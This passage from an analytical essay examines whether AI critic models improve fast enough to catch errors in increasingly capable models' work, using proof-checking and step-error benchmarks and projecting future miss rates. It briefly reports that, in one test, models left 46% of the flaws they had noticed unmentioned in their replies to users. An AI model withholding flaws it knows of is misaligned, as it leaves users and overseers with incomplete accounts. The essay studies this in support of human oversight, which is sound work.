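These rates come from fixed tests, but the work critics review in practice keeps changing. Suppose this year's critic catches 60% of the errors in this year's work, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Next year's critic has three times those odds on the same work, so it catches 82%, a gain of 22 points. If next year's generator makes subtler errors that halve any critic's odds, the new critic catches only 69% of the errors in next year's work, a gain of 9 points.

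Users could still be much better off. If the new generator makes 20 errors where the old one made 40, the number the critic misses falls from 16 to about 6.

On Kong and colleagues' university mathematics problems, GPT models improved about as fast at checking proofs as at writing them. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the share of undergraduate proofs that the model failed to write correctly fell from 47.0% to 35.5%, and the share of invalid proofs that it wrongly accepted fell from 35.0% to 26.7%, a relative drop of 24% in both cases. On doctoral-level problems, writing failures fell by 30%. However, an automatic verifier, not a person, graded the written proofs.

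The explanations didn't keep up with the verdicts. GPT-5.5's average credit on invalid proofs, which also depends on the reasons it gives, rose only from 50.8% to 55.1%, closing 9% of the gap to full credit. Credit per correct rejection fell from 0.78 to 0.75, possibly because GPT-5.5 started to reject proofs whose flaws are harder to explain. Whatever the cause, most of the progress in verdicts was of little use to a reader who needs the reason.

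Newer generators seem to make errors that are harder to find. Wu and colleagues ran the same critics on *ProcessBench* and on their own collection of about 2,200 solutions by stronger models. Three leading open models located the error, or correctly found none, in 83% to 85% of the older *ProcessBench* solutions and 57% to 61% of the newer ones. The Qwen reward model that scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* scored 37.3 on Pandit and colleagues' solutions.

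The generators don't fully explain either drop. The problems also differed, and Wu and colleagues mainly sent experts solutions on which their own verifier gave inconsistent answers. Pandit and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, keeping the problems the same and changing only the generator. The errors that were easiest to catch came from Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three generators, which produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72.

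As models take on harder problems, more of their correct answers also come from solutions that contain errors. In *ProcessBench*, 3.5% of solutions to school problems that reached the right final answer contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% for the hardest olympiad set. Harder tasks reduce models' ability to locate errors more than their ability to notice them. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers agents that use software tools, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on single steps fell by 2.9% between an easier and a harder set of tasks, while its accuracy at naming the first error fell by 16.8%.

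Directly measuring how fast critiques are improving requires a grid, with critics from each year reviewing work from each year. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, a small version of such a grid, larger models were better at critiquing their own summaries even though the flaws in those summaries were subtler. Pandit and colleagues paired each of three critics with each of three generators, but all three models were released within about five months of one another. Adding 2026 models to their grid would take little computing but a lot of human labeling, since labeling 200 solutions took over 500 hours.

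### Is evaluation easier than generation?

Jan Leike, a co-author of OpenAI's 2022 experiment and of the CriticGPT study, argued in 2022 that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, and that this makes it possible to supervise capable AI systems. If he is right, critics start with an advantage and don't need to improve faster than the models they critique. The argument depends on several premises, some with much better evidence than others.

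Checking an answer may not always take less skill than producing one. It does for a sudoku, where anyone can check a completed grid row by row. This is less clear for a proof, because every step must hold, and a checker who can't see the right approach may not know whether a strange step is wrong or clever. Zheng and colleagues had this problem with their expert annotators, who only had to find errors, not solve the problems. When the experts didn't know how to solve a problem, they became hesitant, worked more slowly and produced worse labels, so the researchers had to give them reference solutions.

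Whether verifying facts is easier than producing them also depends on the model. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares how well models do each. On its datasets, GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, verified facts no better than chance, while the larger models in the family did better than chance.

A better generator is automatically a better critic only if skill at producing work brings skill at judging it. On 31 doctoral-level problems in Kong and colleagues' test, the rank correlation between proof writing and overall verification was only 0.21. GLM-5.2 wrote acceptable proofs 36% of the time and had the best verification score of the 11 models, 68.1. GPT-5.5 wrote them 62% of the time but scored 58.0, because it rejected almost half of the valid proofs. Better proof writers did catch more invalid proofs, so skill at writing proofs seems to help models find flaws but not decide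 which flaws matter.

The critic then has to state the flaws it has noticed, which models don't always do. In the 2026 test of flawed user requests, five models failed to mention 46% of the flaws they had noticed in their replies to users. This premise has the most direct evidence against it, although training could plausibly fix much of the problem, since the model already has the information.

The critique must also be easier for a person to check than the work itself. This is often true when the critique names a line and says what is wrong with it, though Wen and colleagues' exam experiment supports the premise only weakly. The premise looks weakest for claims that something is missing, because a reader may have to go through a whole paper to confirm, for example, that it never corrects for a known bias.

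Finally, the advantage has to hold as the work gets harder. Some evidence comes from GPT-5's successors, which improved at writing university proofs and at judging them at about the same rate. That is consistent with a constant advantage and gives no sign that it is growing.

### What these rates would mean if they continued

GPT-5.5 missed 26.7% of the invalid proofs in Kong and colleagues' test. The table shows how long it would take later models to miss only 5%, if missed flaws keep falling at each of the three past rates. The last row instead starts from the credit GPT-5.5 lost on invalid proofs for giving wrong reasons or none, and assumes this loss keeps shrinking as fast as it did between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

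| Assumed rate | Yearly fall | Target | Time from GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As from o3 to GPT-5 on olympiad steps | 84% | 5% of invalid proofs missed | 11 months |
| As from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 on these proofs | 42% | 5% of invalid proofs missed | 3 years |
| As from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 on legal citations | 34% | 5% of invalid proofs missed | 4 years |
| Credit for reasons, as from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | 17% | 90% of full credit | 8 years |

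Models would therefore start giving reliable verdicts on this kind of work sometime between 2027 and 2030, and reliable reasons several years later. These projections are for a fixed set of proofs, and they assume that nobody trains models specifically for the test, that false alarms don't rise as models catch more errors, and that no change as large as the arrival of reasoning models occurs. The last assumption is the weakest. o3, a reasoning model, missed 56% fewer errors than GPT-4.1, which is more than a year's progress at two of the three rates for verdicts, and nobody could have predicted that from an earlier trend.

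The eight-year estimate is probably too long. It is based on a gain of 4.3 points between two models, and developers have so far mostly rewarded models for their verdicts. If more developers also reward models for their reasons, as Kong and colleagues did, explanations could improve faster.

Models may take less time to match the best human reviewers of scientific papers. In Kim and colleagues' study, 13.8% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were incorrect, compared with 7.7% of the top-rated human's. In the three series where false alarms clearly fell, they fell by 29% to 59% a year. At those rates, a successor to GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, would match the top-rated reviewer on correctness between August 2026 and the autumn of 2027, so some current models may already do so. This estimate is rough because the rates come from false alarms about proofs and citations, while many incorrect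 criticisms of papers come from not knowing what is normal in a field. Scientists would have to rate newer models' criticisms to settle the question.

Below about 5%, doubtful answer keys make further improvement hard to measure. In the hardest part of *ProcessBench*, the first three experts agreed on the first error in only 47.8% of the flawed solutions that the team kept, so a critic that disagrees with a label there may be right.
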